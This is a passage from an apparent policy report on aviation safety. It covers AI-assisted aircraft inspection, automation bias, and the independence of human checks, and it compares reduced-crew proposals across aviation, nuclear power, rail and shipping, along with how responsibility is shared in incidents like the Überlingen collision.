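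When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Wanting stronger evidence and stopping sooner are reasonable habits for someone who has learned that almost no images contain a target, which may be why they are so hard to change.

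*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that did not remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Planting extra targets worked better. In the first experiment, 102 students searched images for a T among Ls, and only one image in ten contained one. Adding 50 images in which Ts were much more common, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding Ts in the rest.

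Many countries already require airport baggage screening systems to occasionally insert a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners who score too low in a month get more training. A maintenance company could plant images of known damage in the same way, as long as it kept them out of the aircraft's records and told the inspector immediately afterwards which images were planted.

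However, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets resembled the real ones, so images of cracks would probably do little to help inspectors find trapped water. Planting targets may also be no better than adding a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method can also produce more false alarms. Planted images are still worth using because they let a company measure how many defects its inspectors miss, which it can't learn from ordinary work.

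None of these studies tested aircraft inspectors, whose miss rates could be lower because they often know which spots to examine and what kind of damage to expect there. The research is still a good reason to try AI, since software doesn't become less thorough after a thousand clean images.

### An example with 10,000 images

Suppose a company takes 10,000 images, of which 20 show a defect. An inspector who spends 30 seconds on each image takes about 83 hours to read them all. If the inspector misses 30% of the defects, which is within the range found in the research, they find 14 and miss 6.

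Now suppose the company has software that misses 5% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. It flags 518 images, 19 with defects and 499 without, and clears the other 9,482, one of which shows a defect. An inspector who reads only the flagged images finishes in a little over four hours. Nearly 4% of those images show a defect, compared with 0.2% of the full set, so the inspector is likely to be more alert. If the inspector wrongly dismisses 20% of the flagged defects, the company finds about 15 of the 20 defects.

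The company could also have the inspector read every image without the software and record a result, then look again at any image that only the software flagged. Suppose the one defect the software misses is very faint and the inspector misses it too. The software flags the other five defects the inspector missed, and on the second look the inspector agrees that four of them are defects, so only two get through.

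| Arrangement | Inspector's time | Defects found | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads every image, with no software | 83 hours | 14 | 6 |
| Inspector reads only flagged images | 4 hours | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Inspector reads every image, then sees the software's flags | 88 hours | 18 | 2 |

Reading only the flagged images saves 95% of the time and finds slightly more defects, so companies will want to do it. But the gain in defects found is easily lost. If the inspector dismisses 30% of the flagged defects instead of 20%, the company misses 6.7 defects, more than the inspector missed alone. Even at 20%, the software has to miss fewer than 12.5% of defects for the inspector to do better with it than without it. A test in which the software missed one of 20 defects couldn't show that it meets this limit, because its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. With one miss, the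 test would need at least 37 defects to give 95% confidence that the rate was below 12.5%.

Engineers often set inspection intervals so that inspectors get more than one chance to find a crack before it becomes dangerous. If two inspectors each miss 30% of cracks independently, both will miss the same crack only 9% of the time. Software that misses a crack once may miss it again for the same reason, although the crack may be easier to see once it has grown. A safety assessment should therefore not multiply the software's miss rates as if its inspections were independent.

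### When a human check is independent

The exemption from tool qualification that EASA proposed in its Asia-Pacific paper depends on a full and independent check of the tool's output. An inspector who reads only flagged images verifies every "damage" result but none of the "no damage" results. A wrong "no damage" result can return a cracked aircraft to service. The tool would therefore still need qualification, even though the company could truthfully say that an inspector reviews all the tool's findings.

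An inspector who is required to read every image may still only glance at those the software has not marked. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites medical research in which people relied too heavily on a computer's marks, especially when the marks were there from the start rather than added after the person's first decision. For cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends that the pathologist read each image before seeing the AI's suggestions, and that the software record every disagreement. Telling inspectors how accurate the software is would be a poor substitute, because *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) found that this kind of information can make people's decisions worse in simulated breast screening.

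The UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* already gives maintenance companies a model for independent checks. A second qualified person inspects the finished task, and the company records who did the work and who inspected it. People may inspect their own work only in unforeseen circumstances, which don't include failing to assign a second person to the shift. An inspector who starts from the areas the AI software has marked is not independent in this sense, because the software has already influenced where they look.

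An authority can test whether inspectors' checks are independent of the software by using images of defects that the software is known to miss. Some inspectors would read the images with the software and others without it. If inspectors find 70% of the defects without the software and 65% with it, their checks are close to independent. If they find only 20% with it, they are missing most of the defects they would have found alone, and the authority should require the company to have the tool qualified. Short reading times are a simpler warning sign. An inspector who reads 10,000 images in an eight-hour shift spends an average of less than three seconds on each.

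Once the system is in service, rereading a sample of the cleared images reveals little because defects are so rare. In the example, a sample of 500 of the 9,482 cleared images would have only a 5% chance of including the missed defect. Planted defects are more informative. When inspectors find damage later, the company can also check whether it was already visible in the earlier images.

EASA acknowledges that inspectors may become complacent and that a missed defect can affect safety. It adds that companies already have safety management systems for human factors. This is true but not very reassuring, because these systems can't respond to misses that nobody notices.

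### Evidence from AI inspection

Public evidence on aircraft inspection with AI comes mostly from companies that sell the technology. In Aviation Week's *How AI Developments Could Aid Engine Inspections*, a representative of the software company Aiir said some studies had found that maintenance findings rise significantly after a workshop introduces AI. But the additional findings could be real defects, harmless marks or false alarms. Only a trial with known defects, or careful follow-up of every finding, can distinguish them.

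The strongest trial of AI for finding rare targets in images is MASAI, which screened more than 100,000 Swedish women for breast cancer. Hernström and colleagues published the results in 2025. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the AI group, software sent the highest-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. A 2026 follow-up found that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

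This is good evidence that software can direct people's attention well. It doesn't support reading only the flagged images, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A maintenance company could copy the Swedish arrangement by having one inspector read each image and a second inspector also read the suspicious ones. That would save much less time than reading only the flagged images, particularly if only one inspector reads each image today.

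### Signing for a green light

Case 03 in EASA's survey of aviation professionals describes an aircraft made with a new material and production process, for which existing inspection methods no longer work. A drone scans the structure, and an AI-based system marks each part green (sound), red (unsound) or amber (needs manual assessment). The maintenance expert must then sign off the airworthiness of the whole aircraft.

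Berlenga reports an overall score of 4.36 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, with scores of 4.63 for comfort, 4.28 for acceptance and 4.19 for trust. About 49% of respondents leaned towards accepting the arrangement and 35% leaned against it.

Trust may have scored lowest because the question was whether such condensed output was a sound enough basis for deciding on airworthiness. Three colours give an engineer little to check, and in this scenario the engineer couldn't independently check a green result anyway, because the old methods don't work on the new material. EASA's principle would therefore require the system to be qualified, however experienced the engineer was.

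Respondents who leaned against the arrangement worried most about its effects on people, particularly where their own responsibility would end. One was willing to sign that the automated check had taken place, "but not the quality of the result". A work order could usefully reflect this distinction. The engineer could sign that the scan covered the whole structure, that the software was the approved version and that someone had assessed every amber area. The claim that green areas are sound would rest on the tool's qualification. A signature alone does not settle who has to answer for a wrong green result.

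### When software removes the inspection

EASA's second case is a model that would help companies plan corrosion inspections. Companies now inspect at fixed intervals, which they adjust from time to time based on what inspectors find across the fleet. The model would estimate the corrosion risk for each area of each aircraft from data such as the weather the aircraft has flown in, its cargo and the de-icing fluid used on it. Planners could then bring forward some inspections and postpone others. This could improve safety as well as cut costs, because inspectors would find severe corrosion sooner and would damage aircraft less often while opening them up.

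EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it gives the planner information without suggesting an action, but says that a system that helps the planner decide when to inspect would be Level 1B. It thinks a later version could schedule inspections automatically, at up to Level 3A. In all these versions, people could still inspect an area the software had not selected, but they would have little reason to. Opening the panel makes it easy to check advice to inspect early, but nobody opens it after advice to wait, so a tool that postpones inspections needs qualification even if a planner approves every schedule.

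Suppose a company inspects 1,000 areas a year and 20 are corroded. The software selects 200 areas for inspection, including 16 of the 20. With ten inspectors, each person's inspections fall from 100 a year to 20, but each still finds an average of 1.6 corroded areas, down from 2. Inspectors now find corrosion in 8% of inspections instead of 2%, which should make them less likely to overlook it. But they see far less healthy structure, and new staff need that experience to recognise what is abnormal. Inspectors also lose many chances to notice other problems behind the panels, such as a chafed wire or a leak.

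The software also loses information, because it learns from inspection findings and now gets none from 800 of the 1,000 areas. If the airline moves aircraft to a humid coast or changes its de-icing fluid, the predictions could become wrong without anyone noticing, and the four corroded areas the software failed to select would keep getting worse.

A sensible authority would let the company postpone inspections but set a maximum interval for every area, whatever the software predicts. It would also require inspections of some randomly chosen areas that the software classifies as low-risk. If the company in the example added 100 of these inspections a year, it would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the four missed areas in the first year, and about 80% over three years if the software kept missing the same number. It would still do 70% fewer inspections than before, and trainees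 could do the random inspections alongside an experienced inspector.

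## Deciding whether fewer people can do the job

A maintenance company that does 70% fewer inspections will probably want fewer inspectors. Similarly, aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could monitor the plane alone during cruise, because automation does most of the flying then. To judge such a proposal, a regulator has to work out everything the second person used to do, including the things nobody wrote down as a task.

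### Two proposals for airliners

According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airline rules also require at least two. On long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping while two pilots stay at the controls.

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Two pilots could then fly some long routes that now need three or four. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would be alone in the cockpit for the whole flight.

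Two sets of rules apply to either proposal. Under certification rule CS 25.1523, a manufacturer must show that the minimum crew can handle the workload, which includes controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. Even if a design passed, the operating rules would still require two pilots, so the EU would have to change them. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. An applicant therefore can't use the fact that one pilot is enough for a small business jet to argue that one is enough for an Airbus.

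On 28 September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop issuing exemptions that let one specially trained pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certificated for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Over 18 years, these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certificated for one. Both groups were flying with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show how much a second pilot improves safety. It suggests that extra training is a poor substitute for a cockpit designed for one person, although the FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board. The FAA also found falsified records of pilot checks, and 13 of 14 exemption holders in one category lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended, so an authority that allows a smaller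 crew on condition of special training has to check that the training happens.

### The study EASA commissioned

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research both proposals. For eMCO, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator studied fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the one in an A350 simulator studied normal flight and system failures. The researchers then worked through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, comparing what two pilots do today with what one could do alone. In the version they tested, the resting pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and get a briefing.

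The lone pilot might fall ill or asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but they might not notice if the pilot was awake but confused, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

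The sleeping pilot can't help immediately, because the grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. A procedure could keep the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, but most participants in the A350 experiment found such a rule hard to follow, and especially unrealistic when the woken pilot was the captain. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. That is only mildly reassuring, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

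A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

A lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for 150 minutes, but the average time between toilet visits for healthy people is only a little over two hours.

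Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that eMCO is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems in development, so the researchers could assume little safety benefit from those systems. But an applicant has to prove that a smaller crew is safe, and a regulator can't approve equipment without a description of it.

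The researchers' analysis of costs is less convincing. They expected no savings because they assumed limits on pilots' flying hours would stay the same. Yet they defined eMCO as a way to extend flight time by letting the minimum crew rest on board, which is how an airline would save money.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an aircraft with a single pilot would have to be able to fly and land almost entirely by itself, because the pilot could collapse at any moment. The pilot would then mainly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge warned about this kind of job in 1983, and a single pilot would have no colleague to share it with.

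### What EASA has decided since

In January 2025, before the study was published, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In November 2025, it removed eMCO from its strategic priorities, citing the study. It has also renamed the rulemaking task, which is now about "smart cockpits". EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists that task as on hold.

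EASA has not ruled out smaller crews in the longer term, but new cockpit technology would first have to prove its safety benefit in normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because a second pilot is there if the new equipment fails, and passengers benefit from equipment that works even if the crew never gets smaller. In its *RCO Update* (2025), the US pilots' union ALPA warned that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended.

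### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' case

The manufacturers' best argument is that pilots already spend time effectively alone. EU guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover, so the other can be handling the aircraft for more than an hour without the new equipment that manufacturers propose. An eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot for signs of incapacitation, avoid other aircraft automatically and start its own emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure. Planned sleep might also leave both pilots fresher for the landing, although the study could not establish whether it would.

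Airliner cockpit crews have also shrunk before. In the 1950s, a cockpit could hold five people, including a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. When US pilots objected to dropping the flight engineer from new jets, a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly them safely. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA about smaller crews in 2017, and Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan that would, by 2025, leave one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight. Supporters expect smaller crews to lower costs and ease pilot shortages somewhat.

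Pilots' unions reply that the earlier cuts always left two people who could fly the aircraft. In a paper for the ICAO Assembly, IFALPA argued that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. Besides being a backup, each pilot catches the other's mistakes on ordinary flights. These corrections rarely appear in accident statistics, so a regulator could easily undervalue them. Other aviation workers have joined the campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

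The accident record also supports the unions' position. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilot Incapacitation* lists 98 cases of pilot incapacitation in Australia between 1975 and March 2006. Ten ended in a fatal accident, all ten in single-pilot operations. However, most of the aircraft could not land themselves, so the figures show the risk of flying with one pilot when nothing replaces the second.

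Several of the disagreements between the two sides are about facts that someone could measure.

There is disagreement about whether a machine can notice a sick pilot soon enough. In a 1971 study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues think a monitoring system should match that. This standard may be stricter than necessary for a pilot who collapses in cruise, because the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for several minutes, but too lenient for a pilot who is confused and still pressing buttons.

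They also disagree about how useful a newly woken pilot is. Researchers could test this by waking pilots without warning and giving them an emergency within a minute, which the engine-fire experiment did not do.

The number of mistakes a lone pilot would make in cruise is also unknown. Airlines could start measuring this now by having observers count how often one pilot corrects the other and how often software could have made the same correction.

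Finally, unions tend to compare eMCO with a cockpit with two alert pilots, while manufacturers can point out that in real cockpits one pilot may be napping or both may be tired. The fair comparison is with long flights as airlines operate them today, including those with three or four pilots.

### The 1% rule

Aviation doctors have quantified one part of this dispute for decades. The 1% rule allows a pilot to fly in a two-pilot crew if the predicted chance of medical incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. ICAO explains the reasoning in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its manual of aviation medicine.

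The rule starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. Its designers allowed human failure to cause a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacitation to cause a tenth of that share. The limit for medical incapacitation is therefore one fatal accident in a billion hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1% yearly risk is about one incapacitation in a million hours. The rule assumes that a flight lasts an hour and that only the first and last few minutes, a tenth of the flight, are critical. At other times, the second pilot is assumed to take over safely every time. In the critical minutes, the second pilot fails once in 100 cases. Multiplying the three figures gives one fatal accident in a billion hours:

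1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of one in 100 comes from simulator checks that a British airline's medical director reported in 1984. In about 800 trials without any other major failure, about one in 400 simulated incapacitations ended in a crash, which suggests two crashes. The rule uses one in 100 because the pilots may have expected something to happen. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.8%, so one in 100 is a reasonable allowance for chance but leaves little extra for the pilots' expectations.

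*Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) updated the rule's calculation for the FAA, which had not used the rule.

| Step | Original rule | FAA update |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitations per million hours | 1 | 1.17 |
| Share of flight that is critical | 10% | 3% |
| Failed takeovers in critical periods | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 in 1 billion hours | About 1 in 2.8 billion hours |

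The risk falls mainly because real flights last longer than an hour, so take-off and landing make up a smaller share of each flight. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas also tried failure rates of one in 200 and one in 400, and suggested repeating the old simulator study with industry.

Actual incapacitation seems to be rarer than the limit. In *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, Evans and Radcliffe (2012) counted 40 cases, on or off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in 2004. That is a rate of 0.25%, which they called a minimum. But an airline can't base its safety case on the average pilot, because the rule allows it to employ pilots whose risk is four times as high.

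### What automation would have to achieve

The 1% rule can't justify flying passengers with one pilot, because it depends on a second pilot who is ready to take over. But the same arithmetic shows how good a replacement would have to be. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas use a fuller version of the sum:

accidents per hour = N × [P × C + (1 − P) × D]

N is the number of incapacitations per hour, and P is the share of the flight that is critical. C is the chance that an incapacitation during a critical period causes a fatal accident, and D is the chance that one at any other time does. The 1% rule sets D at zero because an alert second pilot is present.

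In eMCO, D is no longer zero, because the monitor may miss the illness, the autopilot may disconnect, or the sleeping pilot may not wake up or be able to reach the controls. With the rule's original figures, take-off and landing already use up the whole allowance of one accident in a billion hours, leaving none for the cruise. The FAA's figures leave some, but if one pilot were alone for all the non-critical time, the arrangements for replacing that pilot must fail no more than about once in 1,750 incapacitations. The limit would be looser if the pilot were alone for only part of the cruise.

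In single-pilot operations, automation or someone on the ground has to deal with every pilot incapacitation, including those just after take-off. They have to detect the problem, take control, choose an airport and land. If there is one incapacitation in a million hours and the target is one fatal accident in a billion hours, they can fail in only one of every 1,000 cases.

A manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It could run many of these in simulators, but at one incapacitation per million pilot-hours, 3,000 real cases would take three billion pilot-hours, more than a decade of flying by all the world's airlines. EASA's planned tests of the technology with two pilots on board can therefore show how often a monitor gives false alarms, but can't by themselves show that the replacement is reliable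 enough.

Most alerts would probably be false, as with a monitor for the conflict tool. If there were one false alarm every 10,000 hours, there would be 100 false alarms for each real incapacitation.

The 1% rule also leaves out most of the less dramatic problems. According to Rutten and colleagues, pilots in the survey for EASA reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the rate in the 1% rule. The figure is rough because the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of these cases were probably tiredness. But even if only one case in 100 were serious, the rate would be 20 per million hours, compared with one under the 1% rule.

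In *Toward single pilot operations*, Martins, Lieb and colleagues describe how ground operators could take over if an aircraft's only pilot is incapacitated. When the aircraft detects the incapacitation, it disables the cockpit controls, engages the autopilot and alerts a ground operator monitoring several flights. That operator tries to reach the pilot by radio, takes command if there is no answer, and then hands the aircraft to a stand-by operator with no other flights. The stand-by operator picks an airport from a list, agrees a route with air traffic control and sends it to the aircraft, which lands itself.

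The plan assumes that the data link never fails, and it covers only total incapacitation. It lets the pilot take back control in case an alarm is false. A confused pilot could presumably do the same, so the designers would need a way to tell a healthy pilot from a sick one who feels fine.

Ground support also reduces the savings. The plan gives each flight its own ground operator during departure and arrival. If these phases take an hour in total and one operator can watch five aircraft in cruise, a ten-hour flight would need 2.8 hours of operator time. A 90-minute flight would need 1.1 hours, which is most of the time a second pilot would spend in the air. Stand-by operators would add to these hours.

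### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts from a fixed minimum number of operators. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), a site with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls.

A company that wants to use fewer people can apply for an exemption. In 2005, the commission's staff published NUREG-1791, guidance for judging these applications. The method follows the same logic as the commission's general human factors review, from task analysis to tests with crews, but it ends with a specific staffing number. The tests should include the conditions that put the most work on the crew.

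NuScale designed a plant that would run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, an arrangement the table in the regulation doesn't cover. The company first planned for six licensed operators. In 2021, the commission's staff accepted a plan for three, after simulator tests in which crews dealt with problems at several reactors at once.

Tests like this can expose a bad staffing plan, but they use too few crews to show a failure rate of one in 1,000. The stronger evidence is the design of the NuScale reactor, which lets it cool itself for a long time after an accident without any action by the operators. That leaves time to replace an operator who collapses, which an airliner on final approach doesn't have.

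The commission went further in Part 53, a set of rules for new kinds of reactor that it proposed in October 2024. Each applicant would justify its own staffing plan instead of starting from a fixed table. Plants that needed no human action to keep an accident under control could use operators with a simpler type of licence, but someone would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down. The final rule may differ from these proposals.

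For airliners, the equivalent would be an aircraft that could land safely from any point in the flight with nobody at the controls. Rutten and colleagues said single-pilot operations would need something close to this.

### Train crews

US railroads usually run freight trains with an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Many lines now have positive train control, which can stop a train before it passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast. Railroads have argued that this makes the second person in the cab less necessary.

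The Federal Railroad Administration has changed its position on whether trains need two crew members, even though it never had good accident data. When it proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly because the evidence did not show that a rule was needed. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024, the agency issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains.

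The burden of proof shifted between 2019 and 2024, although the evidence changed much less. In 2019, supporters of a second crew member had to show that one person was more dangerous. Under the 2024 rule, a railroad that wants to start a new one-person operation generally has to petition the agency and show that the operation would be safe. It must submit a risk assessment that identifies the crew's tasks, who or what will do them, the hazards and the measures to control them.

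The risk assessment makes the railroad consider the conductor's less obvious work, such as inspecting a stopped train or helping emergency crews after a derailment. But the assessment depends on judgment, and a railroad that wants to save a salary may understate the risk. The agency doesn't require anything as demanding as the nuclear regulator's tests of a working crew.

Accidents do not settle the question either. In July 2013, the only crew member on an oil train parked it for the night without setting enough handbrakes. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident, though many people cite it as proof that one-person crews are unsafe.

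### Ships without a crew on board

In international shipping, the country where a ship is registered approves a minimum crew size for that particular ship and records it in a safe manning document. An owner who installs more automation can ask for a lower minimum.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping body, has been writing a code for ships that run partly or wholly without people on board. In June 2025, its safety committee set a timetable for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in January 2032. In between, countries are supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code.

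Under the IMO's approach, the owner first describes how the ship will operate and defines its "operational envelope", the conditions in which its systems and people can run it safely. The envelope might exclude busy ports or rough seas. The owner then assesses the risks and shows what the ship will do if it leaves the envelope or loses contact with the shore. It might stop, hold position or follow a safe route until someone regains control. Each ship still has a human master, who may be on shore but must be able to intervene.

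An envelope would suit eMCO well. An airline could allow a pilot to fly alone only in good weather, with every important system working and a suitable airport nearby. But the envelope is only useful if the crew can get back to two working pilots before conditions change. If a pilot needs 35 minutes to wake up fully, the forecast has to cover at least the next 35 minutes.

Ships already have a simple version of the monitor that manufacturers want for cockpits. A bridge alarm system prompts the officer on watch to respond at intervals of three to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond, it sounds an alarm on the bridge and, within about half a minute, alerts another officer. This would be far too slow during a landing, but it might be adequate if a pilot collapses in cruise while the autopilot is working. It would not detect a confused pilot who still responds to the prompts.

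### Choosing what to accept as proof

The four industries ask for quite different evidence before they accept fewer people.

| Industry | Usual minimum | Evidence for a smaller crew | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Two pilots | Safety equal to two pilots, with technology that has first proved itself in two-pilot flights | How a lone pilot behaves after months of quiet flights |
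| US nuclear power | Fixed number for each site | Task analysis and crew tests, or a design that needs no human action | Rare failures that a few crews never meet |
| US freight trains | Two people, with exceptions | A risk assessment that the regulator reviews | Hazards that the railroad underestimates |
| Ships under the IMO code | Set for each ship | A defined envelope, a risk assessment and a safe response to failure | Conditions that change faster than people can respond |

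The nuclear industry has the best test for a proposal that keeps people in an important role, because a real crew has to do the work. An aviation authority could combine this test with the IMO's envelope and a takeover target based on the 1% rule. The applicant would define when one person may work alone, test that person in the hardest conditions the definition allows, and show how often the replacement arrangements fail.

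The same approach would apply to air traffic controllers. On the night of 1 July 2002, one controller in Zurich was working at two positions while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, so a visual collision warning and the main phone lines were unavailable. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. One controller could usually manage the traffic at night, but nobody had tested whether one could do so with those systems out of service.

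## Deciding who is responsible when a task is shared

The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart, but he was working without a colleague, a visual collision warning or the main phone lines. A regulator that approves an AI-based system has to avoid making someone responsible for a task they have little chance of doing properly.

### What the law expects of pilots and controllers

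Under international rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for how it flies, whether or not they are handling the controls. They may depart from the rules of the air when this is absolutely necessary for safety. EU rules for commercial flights also make the captain responsible for the safety of everyone on board and give the captain authority to give any command needed to protect them.

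In air traffic control, EU law places the duty to prevent collisions mainly on the control unit. The unit must receive current information about each aircraft's movements, work out their positions relative to each other, and issue clearances that keep them apart. Individual controllers take on part of this duty through their licences and their employer's procedures.

Both sets of rules pair the duty with the means to carry it out, giving the captain the power to command and the control unit the information. Neither sets a minimum time that a person must be given to act. A captain can fairly be held responsible for an autopilot because the captain can see what it is doing and disconnect it. That reasoning is weaker for software that acts on information the captain can't see, or faster than the captain can respond.

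When the UK CAA reviewed an AI assistant for en-route air traffic controllers, it found that nobody had formally defined how the developer, service provider and controller share accountability. The review, in SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), notes that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision. The version the CAA reviewed did not appear to show how uncertain its forecasts were, and it had no way to detect that they were getting worse. Controllers would therefore have been liable for decisions based on forecasts whose reliability they couldn't judge. The developers adopted some of the review's recommendations, so the finished tool may be better.

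### Four questions for each shared task

Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, writing in World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), distinguishes a system's ability to make a decision from its permission to make it. Yi adds that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. An assessor can check for this by asking four questions about every task in the concept of operations:

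1. Who may decide? The answer should cover what happens when the person and the system disagree, and when the person doesn't respond.
2. Who can see enough to object? The person needs information that would reveal a wrong decision, and it can't all come from the system that made the decision.
3. Who can intervene in time? The answer should come from measured response times, including the slowest.
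4. Who answers afterwards? This may be several people or organisations, each for a different part of the outcome.

A person should be held responsible for a decision only if they had the authority to make or stop it, could see what was wrong and had time to act. If a controller doesn't meet all three conditions, the applicant can change the design or the workload, or transfer the responsibility to whoever controls them. The table applies these conditions to the AWARE conflict tool.

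| Question | Advisory mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide? | The controller | Unclear until the provider settles whether silence counts as consent |
| Who can see enough to object? | The controller, if the display shows other traffic and how reliable the predicted paths are | The same, but only if the controller looks within 30 seconds |
| Who can intervene in time? | The controller, because nothing happens without them | The controller for 30 seconds, and after that only by giving the pilot a new instruction |
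| Who answers afterwards? | The controller for the choice; the provider for the tool and the workload | Formally the controller, but this is fair only if tests show that controllers can stop a bad manoeuvre in time |

The last question also depends on records. The pilots' associations want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any moment. Yi also wants the system to record which alternatives it considered and why it chose one. People should be able to dispute the result of a system's calculations, but not necessarily every calculation. The CAA's review gives the example of a system that adjusts an aircraft's control surfaces a billion times a second. People should be able to dispute a sharp turn it makes to avoid another aircraft, but disputing each adjustment would be impractical.

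### Opposite orders at Überlingen

In 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet and carried the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision is close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The controller noticed the conflict late. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), he first told the Tupolev to descend 44 seconds before the collision, when he should have given an avoiding instruction at least 90 seconds before. A few seconds later, TCAS commanded a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the 757. The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. The cockpit transcript in the German investigators'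 report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records a crew member on the Tupolev pointing out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor, in the right-hand front seat, replied that the controller was guiding them down.

It was unclear who had the authority to decide. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators reasoned that TCAS could work only if crews always followed its instructions, but the rules of the time did not state this clearly. The Tupolev's flight manual treated controllers' instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

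Nobody could see the whole situation either. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders, and TCAS had no information about his instruction. The Tupolev's crew knew about both orders but could not see what order TCAS had given the 757. They had about 35 seconds to work out what to do. The 757's crew told the controller about their TCAS descent only about 13 seconds before the collision, too late for him to use the information.

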